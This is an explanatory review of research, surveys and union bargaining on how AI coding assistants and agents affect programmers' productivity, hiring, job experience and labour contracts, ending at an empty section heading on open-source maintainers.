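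The Danish findings can all be true at once. According to Bonin and colleagues, the adopters that shrank employ too few people to affect national totals. A study that follows people who already have jobs could also miss much of the harm if the harm falls on people firms never hired.

The whole decline came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which were about 15% below their path. Larger Danish adopters kept their total employment on its path but moved some of it from jobs exposed to AI to other jobs. That is close to what happened at the firms in the Copilot study, which had about 8,300 employees on average. Their junior hiring moved away from coding, and their technical headcount didn't detectably change.

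Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. A firm that plans to stay small may adopt AI as part of the same plan. Their survey also covers AI of every kind, so it provides little evidence about coding tools in particular.

### More code but little more software

If programmers using AI wrote much more code and firms released much more software, firms might hire more programmers to meet the demand. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tested whether programmers wrote more code and firms released more software, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They had records of about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from some 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted coding assistants or agents early with firms that adopted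 them later or not at all.

| Measure | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and whole projects that teams marked as complete in their planning software. They can rule out an increase of more than 12% after firms adopted agents. Even a 12% increase would be only about 40% as large as the increase in lines of code. The researchers also checked whether teams had taken on bigger tasks, which would hide a real gain, by using machine learning to predict how long each task should take. The average predicted time did not change.

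Much of the extra code got held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that coding was not the main constraint, though agents can also make review slower. The delays also fit the smaller rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

The result may understate what the tools achieved. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the study, suggested that engineers spend some of the saved time on extra testing or tidying up old code, which could save work later without necessarily adding to the count of finished tasks. Jellyfish sells its software to managers who want to see a return on AI, so it has a reason to say the gains exist. The gains may also depend on the code. Michels and colleagues cite field experiments in which developers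 with AI completed 26% more tasks a week, and they suspect that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse in older projects. They note that nobody has designed a study to test this.

Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. For firms that adopted agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the results are consistent with a loss of one engineer in eight. The engineering figure also combines all levels of seniority, so it could hide a fall in junior hiring.

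Their method is also weaker than using contract dates. They assume that firms adopted at different times because some took longer over security checks and approvals, and that employment at these firms would have moved in parallel without the tools. Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot's eventual buyers were on a different hiring path from other firms before they could buy it, which makes that assumption doubtful for employment. This problem matters less for the finding about review, because a firm's growth does not obviously explain why reviewers would start sending back more code.

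Output has risen little and staff numbers have not clearly fallen, so firms seem to have spent much of the time the tools saved on reviewing code. That protects jobs, but only while the code needs so much checking.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Block's job cuts of February 2026 seem to contradict this evidence of stable headcount. If AI was the reason for the cuts, Block needed fewer people for the same work, or expected to, and would not have made the same cuts without AI.

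Block's pandemic hiring and financial troubles make the second condition doubtful, since either would be enough to explain large layoffs. Other firms' behaviour also counts against AI as the main cause, because if AI made mass layoffs necessary, other firms that use it should be making them too. Chen and Stratton studied hundreds of firms that adopted agents, with data up to March 2026, and can rule out an average fall in staff of 3% or more. In the payroll data, which run to June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures of young workers had fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

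An average can't prove anything about one company, and Block may have reorganised its work around AI more thoroughly than most. Two comparisons would help to show whether AI was the reason for its cuts. The first is with firms that grew as fast in the pandemic but use little AI. If they cut as deeply, AI probably wasn't the reason. The second is between Block's output before and after the cuts. If it keeps up its products for several years without rehiring, it did need fewer people, though it may have had too many to begin with.

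Executives can also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. AI would then be a real cause of the layoffs even if the expected savings never came. This matters for forecasts, because a firm that expected too much will have to hire again. Most executives don't seem to expect dramatic cuts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that companies on balance expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to add technical jobs.

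AI may still cause some layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among university-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Claims that AI caused a layoff are doubtful mainly when the company had another obvious reason to cut jobs, as Block did.

### Job postings and seniority

Job postings can show a change in demand before headcount changes. Raymond and Dillon find that firms had about 14% fewer technical vacancies open in the fourth quarter after a contract review, although the estimate is only marginally significant. The vacancies did not stay open longer, so firms were probably looking for fewer people rather than struggling to find programmers with the right AI skills. The count combines junior and senior vacancies.

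Lambert and Schindler offer a different explanation for the decline in junior workers' share of new hires. Using job postings and online professional profiles, they found that the link between AI and employment became much weaker once they allowed for remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners who need help from colleagues nearby. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the post and the other by the worker's age. Remote work remains a serious rival explanation until someone applies both definitions to the same records.

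Job postings are also becoming a less reliable guide to hiring. AI makes them easier to write, and research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that employers respond by posting more jobs with less intention of filling them. A recovery in junior postings would therefore not prove that firms were hiring juniors again.

Payroll records avoid that problem, but they show age rather than rank, so someone who becomes a programmer at 35 looks experienced. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes monthly payroll data for software developers. As of its July 2026 update, employment since November 2022 had fallen substantially among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers.

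## What developers say in surveys and interviews

Unlike payroll records, which show who has a job, surveys and interviews can show how developers experience their work, what they fear and what they would agree to. They are poor evidence of productivity, because METR found that developers misjudge their own speed. They are also poor evidence of job losses, because each respondent sees only one workplace.

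### The same engineers, six months apart

Most surveys question different people each time, so a change in results may reflect only who answered. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) avoided this problem by questioning the same professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Of 158 eligible people in the first round, 95 also answered the second. Nearly half of the second-round participants lived in New Zealand, and most used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or both.

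The engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on each of six tasks. In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code and only 2% reported spending more. No single task's rating changed significantly over the six months, but the overall balance shifted significantly from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. The engineers reported saving less time on these checking tasks than on writing code. Their average rating for checking still stayed just below "about the same", so they didn't report spending more time on it than they would without AI.

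This seems to conflict with the activity logs, in which reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. One possible reason is that the logs cover later tools. Vella and Blincoe also suspect that engineers don't count reading an AI's suggestions as "review". They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for work that the usual categories miss. It covers directing the AI (explaining what is wanted, supplying context and trying again), evaluating what it produces, and correcting the result to fit the existing code. It is broader than code review because directing happens before there is any code to read. The idea comes from participants' written comments, so the study doesn't show how many hours this work takes.

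Research on industrial automation gives some reason to worry about supervisory jobs. Vella and Blincoe quote an older description of monitoring machines as "very boring but very responsible", and cite an experiment in which people who had been monitoring an automated system were slower to take over when it failed. They think software engineers are better off because engineers keep directing the tool instead of passively watching it. Engineers did direct the assistants in their study, but they may do less directing with an agent that works alone for an hour.

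In both rounds, 84% of the engineers said AI had made them more productive. The researchers also asked how AI affected the speed of feedback, the mental effort work required, and "flow", the ability to concentrate without interruption. The share who said AI had made at least one of these worse rose from 14% to 27%, and they complained most often about flow. One engineer reported spending less time "in the zone" because they switched between tasks so often.

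Vella and Blincoe call this a "productivity-experience paradox" and describe the experience of work as eroding, a strong word for their data. On average, the engineers still rated AI's effect on all three aspects as positive, and the lower ratings for flow and mental effort could be due to chance. Only the feedback rating changed significantly, and it improved. The rise from 14% to 27% amounts to about a dozen people, and 82% of the group had changed their mix of tools in the meantime.

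When participants also ranked their concerns about the tools, the share who put maintainability first rose from 3% to 19%, perhaps because some had since had to change AI-written code. Apart from "other", the options covered only technical quality, security, dependency and the effort of learning the tools, so the rankings can't show how many participants worried about their jobs, their pay or the use of other people's code.

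### What Microsoft developers say is new

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 answers it sorted, 45% described familiar work done faster, although the question asked for something new. One developer wrote that they could still do all of it without AI, only more slowly. Another 36.9% of the answers described work that had been out of reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents or writing the tests that determine when an agent has finished. The rest named no specific task.

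How the work that AI newly makes possible affects other people's jobs depends on why developers weren't doing it before. About a third of it was work they could have done but never found worthwhile. One developer used AI to help write a script that replaced 80 hours of tedious website updates. Writing the script took an hour instead of an estimated 30. Nobody would have made the updates without it, so the developer took no work from anyone.

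In the other two-thirds, developers had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity. One developer who used to work only on servers now works on a whole system, and another no longer depends on colleagues for data analysis. Both gained, but the colleagues they used to ask may have less to do, like the specialists in Acemoglu and colleagues' oximeter example.

Choudhuri and colleagues asked about gains but not losses. Three of the paper's six authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Only 8.9% of the 4,000 developers they invited replied, and none of the 331 said AI didn't help with their work at all, so people who dislike the tools may not have bothered to answer. AI models did much of the sorting of answers into categories, which two of the researchers had approved. A researcher who re-sorted 50 answers without seeing the models' choices mostly agreed with them. The percentages are shares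 of answers, so they don't show how much of anyone's week the new work takes up.

The researchers also warn that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. Their survey doesn't measure how common this is, but one respondent feared missing more of the AI's errors as their knowledge went stale. To prevent this, the researchers recommend that developers study the AI's solutions and write down their unwritten standards for agents to follow.

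Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers would be training systems that might replace them. They reply that putting standards into words sharpens a developer's own judgement and helps junior colleagues learn, but they say nobody has settled who owns these records. Taylor wanted managers to hold the knowledge that gave machinists control over their work, and employers could gain similar knowledge from developers if they own the records.

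### Learning the job and getting one

In three studies from 2026, researchers interviewed developers about learning and starting a career. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* draws on interviews with six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers employed in Brazil. Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, interviewed 13 people at four companies, from interns to team leaders. All three studies relied largely on the researchers' own contacts to find participants.

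The Korean students all said they could now get good results without the struggle that coursework used to involve. One got the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned far more in the one where he relied less on ChatGPT. He had tried to do his assignments alone, but gave up because classmates who used AI were getting nearly perfect scores. Advice to use AI sparingly is hard to follow when grades depend on other people's results. It is also hard to follow when employers set deadlines that assume everyone uses AI, as three of the Brazilian juniors said theirs did.

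Most of the Brazilian juniors said they used AI only when they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. Another let AI write business logic he didn't understand for a financial project. The client noticed a mistake in it, and the team had to reverse some operations.

People may not judge their own habits well, though. Nearly all the Brazilian juniors said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. One who admitted it said that with AI he could "probably send a rocket to NASA. But without it, no."

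AI has also changed what junior developers ask their colleagues. In 12 of the 13 accounts that Bastos and Ribeiro collected, juniors now asked seniors whether code fitted the company's rules or the system's design, instead of how to write it. An intern whom Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed was pleased to take up less of experienced people's time. Other participants noticed less discussion within their teams, and the researchers conclude that colleagues are learning less from each other.

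The founder of a Korean start-up said he had let many juniors go in late 2025 with "no impact whatsoever". He asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" But a senior engineer at a large Korean company said that juniors there still did and learned much the same things. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* suggests that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large firms, but its sample of six seniors is too small to test this. The large firms in the Copilot study hired fewer juniors, so even if those hired still learn as before, fewer people may get the chance.

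Almost all the Brazilian junior developers thought a first job had become harder to get. Only two clearly blamed AI, and three described a generally tight market. All the juniors had found jobs, so they can't describe the experience of people who didn't.

### Stack Overflow and the games industry

A dozen interviews can't show how common a view is, but Stack Overflow's yearly survey is much larger. The latest received 30,903 responses, down from about 49,000 in 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Tech Brew (2025) reports that the share of respondents who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while favourable views fell. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that use rose from 62% to 79% over the same period.

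Opinion of generative AI is much worse in the games industry. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) asked more than 2,300 people, 17% of them programmers, what impact generative AI was having on the industry.

| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of AI tools (Stack Overflow) | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| Generative AI is good for the games industry (GDC) | 21% | 13% | 7% |
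| Generative AI is bad for the games industry (GDC) | 18% | 30% | 52% |

Neither trend is as reliable as it looks in the table. GDC changed its survey for 2026 and warns that reliable comparisons between years won't be possible until 2027, although it publishes this one. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use in 2026 and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. Stack Overflow's sample was also much smaller, and together these differences could account for the two-point rise in favourable views. Opinion among game developers fell so steeply that changes to the survey probably don't explain all of the drop.

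Artists were the most hostile group in the games survey, but 59% of its programmers also thought generative AI was bad for the industry. In Stack Overflow's survey, only about 21% of respondents viewed AI tools unfavourably. Part of the gap comes from the surveys asking different questions, since a programmer can like a coding agent and still think that AI-generated art and layoffs are harming games.

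The two groups also differ in experience. Only 36% of GDC's respondents used generative AI at work, and just under half of those used it for help with code. More than a quarter had been laid off in the previous two years, and nearly half of those had not found another job. GDC also published its results in January 2026, before much of that year's growth in the use of coding agents.

Layoffs may explain much of the hostility, but only about 6% of the affected respondents said their employer had named automation or AI as a reason, compared with 43% for restructuring. "Restructuring" can include a reorganisation around AI, so these figures don't establish how many layoffs AI caused, and a worker's account of a layoff is weak evidence of its cause.

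Surveys are better evidence about consent. When GDC asked what guided people's decisions about using generative AI, about 30% of the more than 1,600 written answers opposed any use of it. The main objections were the source of the training data, energy use and the threat to jobs. One senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Stack Overflow's question about favourable views can't measure this kind of objection, because someone may find a tool useful and still think its maker had no right to the data.

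Managers use the tools more than their staff do. In the games survey, 47% of upper management used generative AI, compared with 29% of staff below them. In April 2026, Stack Overflow found that 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. Executives who judge the tools by their own experience may therefore overestimate how much their staff welcome them.

### Enjoyment and access

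Some programmers mainly want a working program and are happy to let an agent write the code. Others enjoy writing code, or work out their design as they write, and find it tedious to wait for an agent and then correct its output. Dash's claim that AI takes away the drudgery of coding and leaves the human part is right for some programmers but not for those who liked the work that the tool now does.

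Given a choice, developers tend to keep the work they enjoy. Vella and Blincoe cite research in which developers were most likely to give AI the work they enjoyed least, tests and documentation, and least likely to give it the work they enjoyed most, new features. An agent that builds a whole feature also does the work developers enjoy, and they can't choose to keep that work if their employer expects everyone to work at the speed of agents.

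People often accept lower pay for work they like, so a job that becomes duller at the same salary is a worse deal. Whether the employer has to compensate for this depends on how easily the programmer could leave. Losing enjoyment is separate from deskilling, since checking an agent's code could take more skill than writing it and still be less enjoyable.

Disabled developers may have a stronger reason to want the tools. Someone who can't type for long could describe a change aloud and let an agent write it. One Microsoft respondent already gives instructions by voice and listens to the replies, though they didn't mention a disability. A ban on AI tools could prevent a developer who depends on working this way from doing as much work, or any at all.

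There is little direct evidence on how many developers this affects. GDC quotes a neurodivergent marketing consultant who uses AI to break large ideas into manageable tasks, but that isn't programming. Neither Vella and Blincoe nor Choudhuri and colleagues report which of their participants were disabled. The argument from access also supports only allowing the tools, not requiring them, and a blind developer who has to listen to pages of generated code might be worse off with an agent.

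### People the surveys miss

Vella and Blincoe included only people who were using AI coding assistants, so they point out that their 84% leaves out people who tried the tools and stopped. Suppose a fifth of the people who try an assistant give it up because it doesn't help. If 84% of the rest say it makes them more productive, that is 67% of everyone who tried it.

Surveys that anyone can answer have a similar problem. The organisers of a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers warned that people who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it (quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*). Social pressure can also distort answers, in either direction. A Microsoft employee may hesitate to criticise a product the company sells, while one game designer told GDC that they hide how they use AI "for fear of backlash".

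The most serious gap in these surveys is that they largely miss people who have left programming or never managed to enter it, who may be the ones the tools have harmed most. Microsoft surveyed only its current developers. The games survey reached some people who had lost their jobs, but probably few who had stopped following the industry. To find the others, researchers would need to start with an old list, such as the graduates of a computing course or a company's former staff, and find out what everyone on it does now.

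## Unions, employers and bargaining over AI tools

In the United States, an employer without a recognised union can usually require programmers to use an AI coding agent, grade them on how much they use it, and record their work to train future agents, without consulting anyone. Unions want to change that, but most of technology workers' demands so far have concerned pay and layoffs rather than coding tools.

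### Employers who require AI

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, published a memo that made using AI a basic expectation of every job there. Performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use, and teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. Lütke argued that the company was growing by 20–40% a year and its staff had to improve as fast.

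Two months later, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers that using AI was no longer optional and that they should consider it when judging performance. According to the report, Microsoft thought too few of its own staff were using Copilot.

Employers often choose their programmers' tools, and a company may have good reason to require practice with a new one. Grading programmers on how much they use it is harder to defend, because they can raise a usage count by giving an agent pointless work. Chen and Stratton's results also suggest that heavier use need not mean more finished work.

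In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), Dan Freedman, a software engineer at Google for 14 years, says the company also has an AI mandate. He said engineers had to do more work with a tool that "doesn't work", and that managers who used to value careful engineering now wanted code shipped quickly. This is one union member's account, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond to Bansal. But a better tool would not resolve Freedman's whole complaint, which is as much about deadlines as about the tool.

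### Recording staff to train agents

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, while they used certain work apps and websites. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) quotes an internal memo that told staff they could improve Meta's models "simply by doing their daily work". According to Quartz's *Meta employee tracking program backlash* (2026), Meta's reason was that agents need real examples of how people use computers. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it.

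Staff were therefore supplying examples to agents that Meta hoped would take over much of their work. On 12 May, employees in at least five US offices put up flyers for a petition against the programme, and Bansal reports that more than 1,600 people signed it. Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce the same month, after moving thousands of people to AI teams. One employee who had to move asked in an internal chat whether they could swap places with someone being laid off.

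On 2 June, Meta let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and let some of them request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). It suspended the whole programme on 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), because anyone at the company had been able to read sensitive data about colleagues. The exposed records included private conversations and information about performance, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed any of the data improperly.

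The petition probably helped staff win the 30-minute pause, but only a security failure stopped the recording. Better storage would address the complaint about privacy, but not the complaint about training a possible replacement. Programmers make a similar complaint about the use of their public code, although Meta had paid for its staff's work.

In April more than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a letter asking for higher severance and longer health cover. They made a similar accusation, claiming that the company had used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. Oracle answered that it would accept only individual letters, and the organisers say nothing came of those either. A recognised union could have made the company negotiate with the group.

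### What four groups of workers asked for

Journalists often describe recent organising in technology as a revolt against AI. The demands themselves are more mixed.

| Workers | Demands about AI tools at work | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| University of California technology staff | A right to bargain over their use | Higher pay, earlier retirement, protection from layoffs |
| Kickstarter staff | Limits on replacing people with AI | A minimum salary and a guaranteed four-day week |
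| Alphabet Workers Union | None in its job-security campaign | Voluntary exit packages, an end to quotas for performance ratings, protection for workers on visas |
| Google DeepMind staff in London | None reported | An end to military use of the company's AI |

The University of California vote was the largest of these. In May 2026 some 2,100 technology workers, including application programmers and database administrators, joined UPTE-CWA 9119, a union that already represented about 6,300 of their colleagues. About 96% of voters were in favour, according to *IT employees across UC vote to join UPTE-CWA 9119 union* (Brumer, 2026). At the time, a state board still had to decide which bargaining unit the new members belonged in.

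AI was part of the campaign but probably not the main reason people joined. On UPTE's recruitment page, *Join the TECH UNION at UC*, 13 employees explain why they want a union. They cite pay, layoffs, health insurance and short staffing, and none mentions AI. The union also had a strong offer on pay, since by its own figures its members' wages rose by 45% between 2018 and 2026, compared with 27% for the average employee without a union. However, Max Belasco, a systems analyst who helped lead the campaign, said in *They just formed the biggest tech worker union in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that many colleagues felt left out of decisions about how the university used technology.

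Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company, had 59 employees under its union contract, including software engineers, and they went on strike for 42 days from 2 October 2025. OPEIU Local 153's *Kickstarter United NYC-OPEIU 153 Declares Victory and Ends 40+ Day Strike* (2025) names two unresolved issues behind the strike, minimum pay and the four-day week, and does not mention AI. Management had rejected every proposal for a salary floor and wanted to keep the right to bring back a five-day week. The contract that ended the strike settled both issues, with a $6,000 bonus for the lowest-paid staff, according to BoardGameWire's *Kickstarter workers celebrate end to 42 day strike* (2025). It also limited the use of AI, although that was not why the employees stayed on strike.

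At Google, the Alphabet Workers Union has put job security first. Freedman told Bansal that the union would make "more powerful demands" once it had an understanding with the company about jobs. Members collected signatures for the campaign outside Google's annual conference, according to NABET-CWA's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers*. The union cannot force Google to negotiate. It has grown from fewer than 400 members in 2021 to 1,400, but Alphabet has more than 100,000 employees in the US, according to CBINEWS's *AI替代引发加剧劳资矛盾* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report.

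In the spring of 2026, 98% of the 300 Communication Workers Union members at the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, voted to seek recognition, according to CBINEWS. They wanted to stop the company from supplying AI for military use. Because the figure covers only union members, it is weak evidence of what other staff think. KQED describes a similar motive in Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who began organising over the use of the company's technology in Gaza. Engineers can object to military uses of AI and still be happy to use coding agents, so the vote is not evidence of opposition to coding tools.

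### What contract clauses on AI require

*Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, by NewsGuild, the main union for American journalists, notes that US employers with a recognised union must bargain if they want AI to do union members' work. Contract clauses make this duty more specific. Few cover programmers yet, but clauses for related jobs show what terms employers will accept.

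The weakest wording in the table below comes from Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which records that the university rejected a campus union's AI proposal. The terms for ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned games company, come from Bloomberg Law, and those for ABC News from CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. Comics Beat's *Kickstarter strike ends* quotes the Kickstarter union's summary of its terms. NewsGuild describes the remaining two.

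| Employer and staff | What the employer must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, campus staff | Hear concerns at a joint committee | Use AI at its "sole discretion" |
| The New York Times, technology staff | Attend a committee on generative AI twice a year if the union asks | Decide alone after the discussion |
| ZeniMax, game testers | Tell the union when AI may affect members' work, and negotiate the effects on request | Introduce the AI once it has negotiated |
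| ABC News, journalists | Give notice, negotiate the effects, and lay off no current employee because of generative AI | Leave posts empty when people go |
| Kickstarter, all union staff | Replace no role with AI, and work with employees if AI changes a role | Cut a role for another reason |
| The New Republic, journalists | Use AI for no layoffs, vacancies or pay cuts, and only as a secondary tool in editorial work | Cut a role for another reason |

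Under a duty to negotiate effects, a union can bargain over retraining, workloads or severance, but the employer usually still decides whether to introduce the tool. Notice helps, because a union can't object to a system it doesn't know about. Unions can also act when an employer breaks a promise about AI. Union members at Politico took the company to arbitration over its AI reporting tools, which led to the tools' removal, according to the trade site Allwork.Space.

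Some journalism contracts let AI eliminate work but require the employer to offer transfers to other roles with training, and better severance for people who leave. These clauses would suit programmers whose work moves from writing code to checking it. Technical.ly's *Automation meets arbitration* reports that other clauses prevent employers from turning productivity gains into heavier workloads. This protection comes closest to addressing Freedman's complaint about Google, and nothing in the table covers it.

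Contract clauses that don't mention AI can matter as much as those that do. If ZeniMax creates a new job title for its testers, it must give 30 days' notice and negotiate the pay, according to Communications Workers of America (CWA) Local 2100's *ZWU CWA TA Summary* (2025). Rajpal fears that freelancers' work will be turned into low-paid checking of an AI's output. If an employer bound by this clause did the same to testing under a new job title, it would have to bargain over the wage. Microsoft had also agreed to stay neutral while its games staff decided whether to unionise, and more than 2,000 of them have since joined the CWA.

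Workers' bargaining rights over AI are less clear at the University of California. Merchant writes that the contract new UPTE members join includes a right to bargain over new AI tools. The union's summary, *Learn more about our contract with the University of California*, lists alternatives to layoff and rehiring rights but no clause on AI. The right may be the general one to bargain over working conditions. UPTE had asked for more in 2024, when it proposed contract language on replacement by "a machine or AI technology" (University of California, *UPTE TX Unit Successor Bargaining Proposals*, 2024). But nurses at the university won a role in selecting and validating AI, according to Murphy's *UPTE-CWA 9119, CNA ratify new UC contracts, secure benefits after negotiations* (2025).

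### Layoffs after the Kickstarter contract

Kickstarter soon showed how hard such a promise is to enforce. On 11 February 2026, three months after the strike, it announced that it was dismissing four union members who had been active in it. One of them, Jason Featheringham, had built and maintained the company's design system, the standard parts used to build its web pages. He says in OPEIU Local 153's *Kickstarter Terminates Union Leaders in Retaliation for Recent Strike Victory* (2026) that Kickstarter gave the system to a new team and his work to outside contractors who use AI.

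Kickstarter told Rascal that it had restructured several teams for legitimate business reasons, had not retaliated against anyone, and was keeping to the union contract (*Several Kickstarter United members have been laid off*, 2026). The union filed charges with the federal labour board and grievances under the contract.

If Featheringham's account is right, a person outside the union now does his old job using AI, and a ban on replacing a role with AI may not cover that. Kickstarter's contract also restricts replacing employees with contractors, and that clause may be more useful here than the one about AI. A clause against layoffs "due to" AI has a similar weakness. Employers seldom name AI as the reason for a layoff, so the union must prove why the employer acted, which is harder than proving that a contractor now does the work.

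Employers can also take workers out of a union contract by promoting them. According to the union, Kickstarter told another active member to choose between a layoff and a management job at the same pay, outside the union. Belasco described a milder case at the University of California to Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026). He said the university moved his specialised work into a non-union title and called it a promotion, and that he lost raises and contract protections as a result. As agents take over routine coding, firms will probably create more titles for people who direct and review the agents, and unions will have to argue over whether those titles should be covered by the union.

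### Works councils in Germany

German law gives staff a say over new technology even where no union has a contract. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents both union members and non-members. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides. Since 2021 the Act has also required employers to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and entitled the council to an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system.

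At a German office with a works council, Meta would have needed the council's agreement to start recording keystrokes lawfully. An employer would probably also need that agreement to count how often each programmer uses a coding agent, since a company account records who used the agent and when.

The Act gives staff much less control over whether they have to use AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to block an employer's policy of letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see the account data, so it couldn't use it to monitor anyone. The court also treated the company's guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which a council cannot veto. On that reasoning, a German employer may be free to require programmers to use an agent but need the council's consent to measure whether they do.

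A works council also cannot forbid job cuts. If a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change that could harm them, such as fundamentally new working methods, it must consult the council and negotiate compensation, but it can then go ahead. The main difference from the United States is that German programmers don't have to win union recognition first. Employees must still elect a council, and many small firms have none.

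### Why most programmers have no union

About 3.5% of people in US technology occupations belonged to a union in 2025, according to CBINEWS, which cites Census Bureau data. Emily Mazo, who studies technology workers' organising at Columbia University, told Bansal that the figure for the private technology industry was just under 6%. The figures may differ because the industry also employs sales staff and others outside technology occupations. But just under 6% is also the rate for the whole US private sector, so Mazo's figure may be for the private sector rather than the technology industry. Either way, few American programmers are covered by any of the clauses in the table.

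For a long time most programmers saw no need for unions. Ethan Marcotte, a web designer who wrote a book about technology unions, says in Smashing Magazine's *Smashing Podcast Episode 66 With Ethan Marcotte* (2023) that he grew up in an industry that thought itself "somehow different and better" than earlier ones. The argument against unions was sensible. A well-paid programmer who could find another job within weeks could leave a bad employer, and a union would charge dues and might tie rewards to length of service. A Meta employee in London told Bansal that colleagues used to think high pay was a fair trade for some risk of a layoff.

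The argument weakens as other jobs become harder to find, which is the loss of bargaining power that Dash describes. Freedman says conversations about organising at Google doubled in a year. In a survey by Blind, an app where employees discuss their companies anonymously, 67% of 1,900 technology workers said they might join a union. But that answer doesn't commit them to joining, and people who use Blind to complain about work may be keener on unions than most. Google's union also has to recruit office staff, remote staff and contractors who may never meet.

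New programmers have a better reason to hesitate. UPTE's contract bases layoffs on seniority and gives staff facing layoff first claim on vacancies they are qualified for. This protects existing staff well but can leave fewer openings for newcomers, and in the Copilot and payroll studies the harm came mostly through hiring. A promise not to lay people off because of AI doesn't help graduates the firm never hired. Of the clauses above, only The New Republic's explicitly deals with vacancies.

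### Whether unions oppose the tools

Most union officials who talk about AI accept that it can be useful but object to how employers introduce it. In *Making AI Work for Labor* (Rodriguez, 2026), Brittany Stinson of DC 37, which represents public employees in New York City, says that AI can support employees but that employers are also using it to displace them. She wants unions "at the decision-making table". UPTE's president, Dan Russell, told Brumer that the people recommending AI to the university were management consultants who lacked the workers' expertise. Even The New Republic's strict clause allows journalists to use AI as a secondary tool.

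Some workers go further. Freedman thinks the tool he has to use doesn't work, and some game developers reject generative AI altogether. But neither the Alphabet Workers Union's campaign nor the Kickstarter contract asks for a ban on coding agents. In May 2026, members of the New York Times Guild rallied for stronger AI protections alongside health care, hybrid work and pay (Smith 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*).

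Employers can find it hard to distinguish opposition to an AI tool from demands about how it is used. A company that buys coding agents to save on wages gets little from them if it promises not to replace anyone, so it will treat a demand for that promise as opposition to the tool. A company that wants its current staff to build more gives up much less by agreeing.

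## What open-source maintainers object to

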